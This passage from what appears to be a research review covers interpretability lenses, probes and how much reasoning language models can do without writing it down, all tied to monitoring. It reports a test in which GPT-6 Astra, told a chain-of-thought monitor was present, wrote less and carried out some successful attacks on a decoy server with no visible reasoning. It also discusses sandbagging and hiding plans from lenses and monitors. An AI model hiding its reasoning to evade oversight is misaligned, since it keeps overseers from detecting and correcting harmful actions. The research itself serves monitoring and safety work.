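The objection doesn't undermine what the lens does find. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the lens's direction for a word is still the one in which a small push raises that word's score most, on average across contexts. The exchanges directly test whether that average applies to a particular prompt. When an exchange makes the model say "6" instead of "8", the direction applies to that prompt, even though it came from an average over unrelated text.

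Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, raise a different problem, though they don't present it as one. They prove that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would be

J(l) = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where h is the activation, y is the average of the final residual stream over the current and later positions, and Cov is the covariance. The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary linear regression, the best linear forecast of y from h. A lens that forecasts is liable to skip ahead to the answer, so in this case the Jacobian lens would lose much of its advantage over the tuned lens.

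Ostrow and colleagues point out that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few of their values are vastly larger than the rest. The two lenses also behave differently in practice. But the result still means that the Jacobian lens isn't guaranteed to show only what the model has computed so far. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from treating the remaining layers as linear were both larger in earlier layers. Early readouts therefore need the most support from interventions.

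A small share of the position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' strength, and the rest add noise. Using only the strongest 10 to 20 per cent of positions made the lens considerably better at finding the right intermediate concepts.

### Why small and large models seem to disagree

Csordás and colleagues found little sign that open models use more layers for problems with more steps, while the experiments on Claude show steps in the right order. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's researchers picked prompts with a known intermediate result and looked for it where it should appear. This avoids the averaging that can hide such steps.

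Models may also differ. The large Claude models did better than Haiku in the exchange test, but by only eight prompts out of 50, and Opus did no better than Sonnet. Gurnee and colleagues write that they don't know how the representations they found depend on model size. Even so, a frontier model that can solve a three-step sum without writing anything down must do more useful work in one forward pass than a model that can't.

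The findings of Biran and colleagues suggest how this could happen even if the models reason in the same basic way. If a weaker model identifies the unstated fact too late, it has no suitable layers left for the second step. It will get the answer wrong or fall back on a shortcut, and researchers will see little evidence of composition. A stronger model that identifies the fact earlier will look as if it reasons in a completely different way. The readouts from Gemma 3 4B fit this account, as do the results from the family stories, in which some fairly small open models used more layers to combine information from longer chains.

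The results also depend on the subject of the questions, even within one model. In another experiment on Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used prompts that name something directly, such as "the capital of France is", and exchanged the named item for another of the same kind. With countries, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. With number words, it never did at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens's directions for number words may not match the ones the model uses. Either way, testing only countries would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only numbers.

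A useful experiment would run the same exchanges on the same questions in models of different sizes, and also measure how each model's layers depend on one another. Until someone runs it, the most likely explanation is that small and large models both take steps on questions that need them, but small models complete the steps less reliably.

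## Readable information and information the model uses

Gurnee and colleagues read "spider" from the model and also exchanged it for "ant". Reading the word alone would have shown only that a tool could find it. Information is present in an activation if the model has computed it and stored it there in some form, decodable if a particular tool can extract it, and used if what the later layers compute depends on it.

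A tool can find information that the model doesn't use, and it can also miss information that the model relies on. For example, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that such information may not appear among the logit lens's top words.

Even showing that information is present in a model is harder than it sounds. A powerful probe trained on the embeddings of city names could learn to output "Texas" for "Dallas" before the model's first layer has run, because the probe itself would have learned which state each city is in. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They give each word a random label and train the probe on those labels. A probe that learns random labels as easily as real ones is probably memorising words. Similarly, *Beyond Decodability* (2026)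 notes that a probe that seems to read a word's grammatical category may only be recognising the word.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build a long catalogue of what activations contain, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the directions their probes had found and measured how much worse the model did. They found that the model didn't necessarily need a property just because a probe could read it easily.

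### A truth probe that reads more than the model uses

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a single probe matter. The probe detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The researchers instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. This dictionary had 16,384 features.

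The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in it. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many features were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the answer for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent.

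Some of this gap comes from the selection method, because the researchers picked the shared features partly for their influence on the output. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for features only the probe relied on. Still, much of what an accurate probe reads can have little effect on the answer. Such a probe may work well as a detector, but further training of the model could change the features the probe relies on without changing the model's behaviour.

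Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest, either. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features evidently supported the answer "True", whether or not it was correct.

### "Spanish" in four tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same readable word for some tasks but not for others. They gave the model short passages in a language that the text never named, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced that name with another language's at the tokens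 of the question.

A second experiment concerned the number of characters in a line. A model that continues a passage with fixed-width lines has to know roughly when to start a new line. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models count characters for this purpose. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue the passage, state the line's length, or give the first letter of that number. They then exchanged every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties.

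| Task | Does the lens show the fact? | Example result of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence in the passage | Yes | Still detected |
| State the length of a line | Yes | "65" instead of "46" |
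| Give the first letter of that length | Yes | "S" instead of "F" |
| Continue with lines of the same width | No | Line breaks in the same place |

The results were similar across all eight passages in the language experiment and all eleven in the line experiment.

Someone who read "Spanish" while the model was continuing the passage would have identified the language correctly, but the continuation did not depend on that readout. The exchange did not change the passage, so the model could still attend to its Spanish words. The model seems to hold the language in more than one form, and the lens shows only the form the model uses to name the language and reason about it.

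In the line-width experiment, the reverse happens, and the model uses information that is missing from the lens's readout. It broke its lines in the right place while the readout contained no numbers. When the task was to state the length, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the example passage. They appeared at even more positions when the task was to give the first letter, although the model never wrote a number in that case. The exchange adds little evidence here, because if no number is active in the lens's directions, there is hardly anything to exchange, and the line breaks would probably have stayed in place anyway.

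A readable word also may not describe what the model takes to be true. When Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python, the lens showed "python" much more strongly. They also used a probe for the code's real language, from which they had removed everything the lens could read. This probe responded strongly to real Python code but barely to the instruction. By contrast, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the probe for tense, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

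Whether the model uses a concept can depend on the layer. The researchers described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then asked the model to name the country or to name a different one. After they removed "France" in the earlier layers where the lens works, the model could still name France when asked to. But when asked for a different country, it failed to avoid France about five times as often across 63 such prompts. Removing "France" in later layers made the model less likely to say it in either task. The early representation apparently helps the model avoid the word, and the later one helps produce it.

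### How much of an activation the lens covers

The lens has a direction for every token, so some combination of its directions could reproduce any activation. To measure what the lens covers, Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a small number of directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The best such combination is the lens component of the activation, and the rest is the remainder.

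The lens component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Variance depends on squared length, so a component 3 units long in an activation 10 units long accounts for 9 per cent. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features. At most about 15 per cent of the features lined up with a few lens directions, not counting those that simply produce the next word. Many of the others marked routine details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

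A small share of the variance can still matter a lot, and the researchers tested this on 90 two-hop questions. As in the arithmetic experiment, they found a direction for each unstated fact, such as China, by comparing average activations rather than by using the lens. They split this direction into a lens component, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped each part for the matching part of another country's direction.

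| What the researchers exchanged | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 60% |
| The lens component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The lens component had more than twice the effect of the remainder, despite being much smaller. The last row shows a test of how the remainder has its effect. When the researchers exchange the remainder at one layer, later layers might compute the new country from it and add that country to the lens's directions. To prevent this, they kept the amounts of the original fact along those directions at their normal values, and most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

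This is good evidence that the lens finds the part of the representation that matters most for two-hop reasoning. It doesn't quite prove that the remainder works only through the lens's directions, because holding the coordinates fixed also keeps "China" active, which favours the original answer. The 6 per cent could therefore mean that the lens component outweighs the remainder when they conflict.

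The result may not carry over to other models. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate fact across the whole set of two-hop questions. The reviewer's team also failed to reproduce the arithmetic results, possibly because they made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. The lens can evidently show an intermediate fact in a model where researchers have not established that the answer depends on it.

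### What happens without the lens's directions

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a broader suppression test. At every token, across a band of layers, they set the activation's component along each of the ten most active lens directions to zero. They spared the directions for the words the model was most likely to output next, so that the test would mainly affect its reasoning. The light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers.

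Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost all of the two-hop questions correctly, but almost none with heavy suppression. On ordinary text, most of its next-token predictions changed much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the text implied but didn't state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name.

In tests on fourteen tasks, even heavy suppression had almost no effect on the model's ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge a text's sentiment, or find an answer in a passage. But the model did far worse at analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher, falling well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model without suppression. Its maths performance dropped less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replaced some of what the model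 would otherwise have kept in the lens's directions.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a division between automatic processing, which doesn't need the lens component, and flexible reasoning, which does, but the results don't divide that cleanly. Most of the tasks that survived suppression of the component let the model pick from given options or copy from the prompt, while most of those that suffered required it to produce its own answer. Models with whole layers removed show a similar split, so some of the damage may occur because free-form answers are easier to disrupt. Trivia questions also suffered, though recalling one fact seems fairly automatic. They suggest that we could define a task as automatic if it survives suppression, but that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the lens component.

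### "Texas" at two tokens

Two-hop questions provide the clearest evidence that models use what the lens shows, but also a clear case where models don't. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, 25 about American cities and 30 about cities elsewhere.

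At the city's token, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7. The logit lens didn't do so until layer 22, so whether the state could be decoded between those layers depended on the tool. The state also appeared at the last token of the prompt, typically at layer 23, and the capital followed there at layer 27. Anyone who read only the last token would see "Texas" and then "Austin" and naturally conclude that the first led to the second.

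The researchers tested this by replacing Texas with California at each of the two tokens. At the city token, the answer changed to match in 92 per cent of trials with American cities and 98 per cent with the others. At the last token, it did so in at most 8 and 22 per cent, respectively. In the Dallas example, the replacement at the last token made the model say "California" instead of "Sacramento", so the model didn't use the new state to look up a capital.

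Zahedi and colleagues also copied entire activations from a prompt about another city. Copying at the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying at the last token changed it only from layer 25 onwards. They conclude that the model finds the capital using the state at the city token, and that the "Texas" at the last token is readable but unused.

This is the most likely explanation, although a failed exchange is weaker evidence than a successful one. As with the failed exchanges in Claude, the last token could still contain Texas in a form that the exchange didn't change. The successful exchanges were also strong, adding four times as much of the new state as they removed of the old.

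For questions about cities outside the United States, the order of readouts can mislead in the other direction. Exchanging the country at the city token changed the answer almost every time, so the country did affect the answer. But at the last token, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country, or earlier, in 77 per cent of cases, which on its own would suggest a memorised shortcut from city to capital.

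### When the lens shows nothing

*MicroLens* also describes information that is present but that neither lens can decode. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model words to translate into French or to match with their opposites. When they replaced the whole activation at the word's token with the one from a prompt containing a different word, the model gave the new word's answer in 80 to 88 per cent of trials, so the activation held the information the model needed. But exchanging the two words along either lens's directions worked in at most 7 per cent of trials. At the token "comfortable", the Jacobian lens showed only formatting marks through layer 12.

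Words with more meanings tended to rank lower in the readout. Zahedi and colleagues think this is because the lens averages over many contexts. A country's name has much the same effect in every context, but the effect of a word like "flat", which has 24 dictionary senses, varies. The lens ranked "comfortable" among its top five words only at layer 23, after later tokens had already received the relevant information from it.

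Like the older lenses, the Jacobian lens can show only pieces of a concept that takes more than one token, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend it with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word would appear, then averaged the model's activations at those points to get a direction for the word.

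On 126 two-hop questions, the template lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on the longer ones. The researchers could also use the new directions to change the model's answers. When they replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". They couldn't get this result using the fragments of the names. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and it can find only words on its list.

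An empty lens readout is informative only if the lens would probably have shown the concept had it been present. Suppose a plan is present in a model's computation in 10 per cent of cases, and the lens never shows the plan when it is absent. If the lens shows the plan in 90 per cent of the cases where it is present, an empty readout lowers the probability of the plan from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the lens shows it in only 10 per cent of those cases, an empty readout lowers the probability only to about 9 per cent.

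*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of silent reasoning about chess, tested the Jacobian lens on reasoning that the model had written out before applying it to silent reasoning. At layer 28, the Jacobian lens identified the upcoming chess piece about 94 per cent of the time, while the logit lens almost never did. Neither lens could read "rook", because the model splits that word into several tokens. An empty readout from the Jacobian lens was therefore fairly good evidence that the model wasn't representing any of the other pieces, but it wasn't evidence about rooks.

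The same check is much harder for a hidden plan, because researchers rarely have examples in which they know that a model has one. They can't infer from success with chess pieces or countries how often the lens would miss a hidden plan. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the lens's directions, as line breaking does.

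## How much reasoning can stay unwritten

A plan that no lens can read is less of a problem if the model has to write it down. So how much a monitor can miss by reading only text depends on how many dependent steps the model can complete in its activations, where each step needs the result of the one before.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain step-by-step problems once the input is long enough. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues summarise the reason in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026): results only travel upwards through the layers, so the model eventually runs out of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof relies on a widely believed conjecture about circuits, as do the limits on planning that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe.

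One such problem is keeping track of a changing state. Suppose someone lines up five cups and swaps two at a time, and the model has to work out the final order from a list of the swaps. A model with a fixed number of layers can't always get the order right in one pass if the list is long enough. If it can write down the order after each swap, each new pass has only one swap to deal with.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the list has to be, and it could be very long. A model could combine the first two swaps into a single rearrangement while also combining the third and fourth, and so on. It could then combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,000 swaps take only ten rounds. If a round took three layers, a model with 60 layers could in principle handle about a million swaps. We need experiments to find out how many swaps trained models can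 handle.

### Tracing a path back to its start

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) tested this with star graphs. A star graph has several branches of equal length that start from the same point, such as S–A–B–C, S–D–E–F and S–G–H–I. The model receives all the connections in random order, plus the starting point S and a target at the end of one branch, such as F. It has to reply at once with the first point on the way to the target, which is D.

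Nothing about D itself distinguishes it from A or G. The model has to find that F connects to E, E to D, and D to S. Xu and colleagues count one step for each connection, so this graph takes three. That slightly overstates the steps needed, because a model that has learned the length of the branches can stop at D without checking that it connects to S. A model that can't trace the path can only guess among the three branches.

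They trained each model on graphs of a single length and gave it feedback only on the final answer. They counted a model as capable of a given number of steps if, for at least one number of branches, it did better than chance at a very strict level of significance, even if it was often wrong.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
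| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning turned off | Prompted without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning turned off | Prompted with examples | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Tested on longer graphs than in training | 8 |

The first and third rows differ very little, although the small transformer has 1.6 million parameters and Qwen 3 32B has 32 billion. Larger models were much better at handling many branches, but only a little better at handling long ones. The prompted models failed on a graph with only 13 points when its two branches were six steps long, although they solved larger graphs with shorter branches.

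The last row of the table suggests why. Models trained on five-step graphs did better than chance on graphs of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. The models evidently had enough layers for eight steps, but training directly on the longer problems failed to find a way to use them. A model that gets four steps out of six right is no more likely to name the correct branch than one that gets none right, so feedback on the final answer doesn't reward partial progress. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems, which lets a model learn the easy cases first and extend them.

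The mistakes on longer graphs also fit this account. Of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors, 95 per cent were points on the correct branch, where the model had worked back from the target but stopped too soon. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the path one point at a time, and these models solved 20-step graphs, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

Xu and colleagues see the results as support for monitoring written reasoning, because a model that can't learn to plan silently has to plan in text. Their argument holds for models with ordinary training on this kind of task. But in November 2026, Ashuach and colleagues found that suitably trained models can plan several times deeper without writing. So the low numbers in the table are a poor guide to what the architecture allows, and a developer can't assume they apply to a new model without testing it.

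### Frontier models that answer at once

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. The usual measure is a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI put Astra's horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes when the model had to answer in a single forward pass, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

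OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks with reasoning turned off. These included tasks that require a number immediately, where a model can't move its working into the answer or into a call to another program. OpenAI has no current plans to let users turn reasoning off completely, but the ability still matters because a model that normally writes a chain of thought can leave things out of it.

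A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), covers 37 sets of tasks, from arithmetic and chess to detecting sabotage. It shows how uncertain such figures are. The researchers fitted a curve that amounts to

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is the time people need, h is the time horizon, and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On the 31 sets with short answers, the best fit had h at 2.5 hours and s at 0.28. This curve is extremely flat. It falls from 80 per cent at one minute to 64 per cent at 19 minutes and 50 per cent at two and a half hours, so a small change in the data can move the horizon by hours.

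Astra got at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Their own best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. A reader commenting on the post objected that the upper end comes almost entirely from the assumption of total failure, and would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, which seems the safer conclusion. Even 8 minutes is well above the 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5, and above what the researchers had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted a horizon of over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s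 no-CoT Time Horizon*.

Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 were uneven. On a task that requires up to ten lookups in a row, accuracy rose from 63 to 100 per cent. On competition maths it rose from 39 to 77 per cent, and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 from 1 to 55 per cent. On sudoku it rose only from 25 to 31 per cent.

### Minutes are not steps

A time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how many steps a model must do in sequence. A maths problem may take a person half an hour because there are many approaches to try, but a model could try them in parallel or recognise the right one from similar problems. Questions that require chaining facts together measure sequential steps more directly.

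*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), an informal study, put 24 newly written questions to Astra and Sol, at least 20 times each, and checked that neither model used any reasoning tokens. One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave a certain city's airport its name. The versions differ in how the question identifies the city:

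| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a fact that the model must find before continuing, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. The study puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The questions were new, so Astra can't have memorised the answers, but it may have skipped an occasional step through an association between two facts.

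A person who knew all the facts could answer the last version in under two minutes, but Astra got it wrong four times out of five. So a 30-minute horizon on maths doesn't mean the model can carry out 30 minutes of step-by-step planning in one pass. Nor are four or five steps the limit on every task, since Astra followed ten lookups without an error. Recalling a fact is harder to fit into a pass than reading an entry from the prompt, because the layers that store the fact may already have run.

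The study's author guesses that zero to three hops of reasoning would be enough for a model to deliberately do badly on a test, but that escaping its developer's control would take many more.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI conclude

Anthropic has described the same limit in words for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview doesn't mention something in its written reasoning, the model has to do any thinking about it within its forward passes, which limits how sophisticated that thinking can be.

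Two findings support the claim. Mythos Preview had a much longer time horizon on maths with written reasoning than without it. Paraphrasing that reasoning didn't harm its performance on maths, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording.

Anthropic also considers filler tokens, which have no relevant content, such as "1 2 3". They help Mythos Preview a little, because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. But the extra computation has to be almost entirely parallel, because a longer input doesn't let results from later layers reach earlier ones.

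Even parallel work can help a good deal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 percentage points. A text monitor would see only the numbers from 1 to 500, which contain no information about the problem.

The evidence is more encouraging for text monitors on tasks that need long reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary programming tasks and told it to also solve a maths problem and hide the answer in its code. The maths problems normally take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else.

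However, models can complete some short tasks without writing out their reasoning. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. When nobody had mentioned monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. After receiving a message that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks contained no chain of thought.

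This doesn't show that Astra planned a whole attack in one forward pass, because its commands and their results go back into the input. An agent can therefore work through many passes without writing any reasoning. The steps then show up in its actions, and a monitor that could see the actions caught every attack. Monitoring actions works less well when the harmful act looks innocent, as a deliberately wrong answer does.

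### Running the same layers again

The limit on unwritten steps depends on the model having a fixed number of layers, and some newer designs loosen that limit. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has two layers that run once at the start, four that repeat, and two that run once at the end. The user chooses how many times the middle four run. With 16 repetitions, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers before the model writes a token, and with 64 it passes through 260.

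Looping can help even when the total number of layer steps stays the same. Suppose again that a model identifies France at layer 20 but stores its knowledge of currencies in layer 10. A model with 80 different layers can't return to layer 10 in the same pass, but one that runs 40 layers twice reaches layer 10 again with "France" already in the residual stream. Writing out "France" would also let the model use it at layer 10, on the next pass, but then someone could read it.

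*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* suggests looping as a possible explanation for Astra's results. The news site Forkast reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, and linked this to the model's less readable reasoning. But according to Sify, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that nothing public confirms looping as the cause. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. That ability has grown along with what Astra can do without a chain of thought. So we don't know how much of the jump in Astra's results comes from looping, and a more capable model with ordinary layers might have shown some of it too.

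### Does the Jacobian lens survive a loop?

We might expect a looped model to be easier to read because it uses the same weights on every run. It should therefore store a concept in the same directions each time, and one lens should work for all the runs. Looping is also the clearest case of the refinement view, on which each run should improve the draft of the output.

Wang and Reid tested this in September 2026 on Huginn and on Ouro, which runs its layers four times. The Jacobian lens still works on these models, but only over short distances. They found meaningful words with it in both models, and swapping concepts along its directions changed the models' output.

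One cause is that the lens averages effects across contexts. The further a change is from the lens's target layer, the more its effects differ between contexts and cancel out in the average. Ouro's average map scored 0.13 to 0.3 across more than one run, on a scale where a map that leaves every vector unchanged would score 1. Ordinary models also have this problem.

Ouro has a second problem, which comes from the loop. Wang and Reid followed the unstated concept "Italy" in the riddle about the country shaped like a boot. In the ordinary Qwen model, the lens's map had preserved "Italy" even at a cosine similarity of 0.19. Between Ouro's second and third runs, the similarity was higher, at 0.31 to 0.45, but the straight-line map from one run to the other lost "Italy", even though both runs contained it.

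They attribute this to Ouro's training, which required a good prediction at the end of every run, not only the last. Each run therefore turns its conclusions into something close to output tokens, and the next run translates them back into its own internal form. This translation isn't linear, so the lens can't capture it. At the ends of the runs, where training required a prediction, even the simple logit lens works well, and its top word matches the model's final choice up to 92 per cent of the time. One layer before the end of the last run, it matches only 71 per cent of the time.

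Huginn had no such training, and "Italy"-like content does carry over from one repetition to the next. The expectation about shared weights was partly right here. Lenses that Wang and Reid fitted to different repetitions, at the same distance from their targets, were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991). But each lens worked only about two repetitions ahead, so to read all 16, the researchers had to aim a lens at the end of every repetition. Earlier, in 2025, Lu and colleagues had compared two simpler readouts of Huginn's states, which disagreed, and found little evidence of a readable chain of thought.

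Concepts are also harder to change in a looped model, which makes its readouts harder to check. In Ouro, researchers have to make a change again in every remaining repetition, because each one tends to rebuild the original concept. Huginn also recomputes its concepts at every repetition, because it receives the original input again each time. A change to Huginn works only within about two repetitions of the layer where the lens is aimed. Wang and Reid could redirect concepts that Huginn had computed itself into its answers 98 per cent of the time, but when they inserted a concept from outside, the model named it in none of 97 trials.

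Truly repeated computation therefore isn't necessarily easier to read than a stack of different layers. Reusing the same weights makes the lenses alike, but the states at different repetitions may still be hard to translate into one another or into words.

### Chains of thought without words

Another way past the limit is to keep the chain of thought but leave out the words. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the final residual stream vector back in after each pass instead of a token. In symbols, an ordinary chain and a continuous one continue like this:

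next input = embedding(chosen token)

next input = h_final

where h_final is the vector from which the model would otherwise have chosen a token. The vector starts again at the first layer, so six rounds of a 16-layer model give it up to 96 layers in a row before the answer begins. A monitor that reads text sees only the answer.

In August 2026, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov asked in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* how much this weakens monitoring. They compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used continuous chains. CODI is trained mainly to match the internal state that a model with written reasoning has just before it answers. SIM-CoT is trained the same way, but with an added decoder that must turn each vector back into the matching written step, such as "3 × 400 =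 1200".

The monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. The researchers asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with a correct one, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer only when the hint was there. The researchers used correct hints because a monitor could spot a copied wrong answer from the answer alone. The original models didn't rely on hints consistently, so the researchers first trained all four versions to do so.

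On school maths, reading the written chain helped text monitors a lot. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last line of its working 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when it didn't. On common-sense questions, where almost any answer can be made to sound reasonable, a comparable mismatch occurred in only 26 per cent of cases, and the written chain didn't help text monitors. To check that the mismatch was what helped the monitor, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint cases with reasoning from other questions chosen at random, and the monitor became much more accurate.

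For the continuous chains, they turned the vectors into text with the logit lens and trained a monitor on that text. On maths, this worked as well as monitoring written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the logit lens produced mostly short, unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's decoder, which was trained to turn such vectors into text, didn't improve the monitors on either task. On the common-sense questions, its output was always a variation on "People ...".

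The most reliable monitor overall was a probe on the activations at the answer itself. On new sets of questions, though, it did much worse for some versions than for others:

| How the model reasons | New maths questions | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Written chain | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Continuous chain (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Continuous chain (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 |

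The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case of hint use above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to activations matter more than whether the reasoning is written. The table supports this for maths. For common-sense questions, the probe's score fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT when the questions changed, but only by about 0.05 for the other two versions. This suggests that monitors for continuous chains may be more fragile.

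The model is also tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained it to show the behaviour they were looking for. Most importantly, the probe worked well on the version that did no reasoning, so it can't have been detecting reasoning steps. It was trained on labelled examples to recognise one known behaviour. Developers may still be able to detect known behaviours this way when reasoning moves out of text, but they would lose the ability to notice something they hadn't thought to look for.

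## Monitors that follow a prediction through the layers

If the refinement view is right, a monitor might detect misbehaviour it was not trained to recognise. Every layer would hold a version of the same prediction, so one kind of readout would work at every layer. The monitor could learn what this series of readouts, called the prediction trajectory, looks like on ordinary inputs and flag departures from it.

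Suppose a model screens payments. On ordinary requests, its readouts give "approve" a probability of 40, 55, 70 and 90 per cent at four successive layers. On one request, they give 10, 12, 15 and 90 per cent. The answer is the same, but something changed the prediction abruptly near the end. A monitor could flag this request without a definition of the problem to detect, but it couldn't identify the cause, because the probabilities don't show why the model chose "approve".

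A developer can already check the model's final prediction before releasing the token, so seeing the answer a few layers earlier would save a little computation but wouldn't prevent any additional harm. These monitors are therefore useful only if the prediction's trajectory through the layers contains information that the final prediction lacks.

### Malicious prompts as outliers

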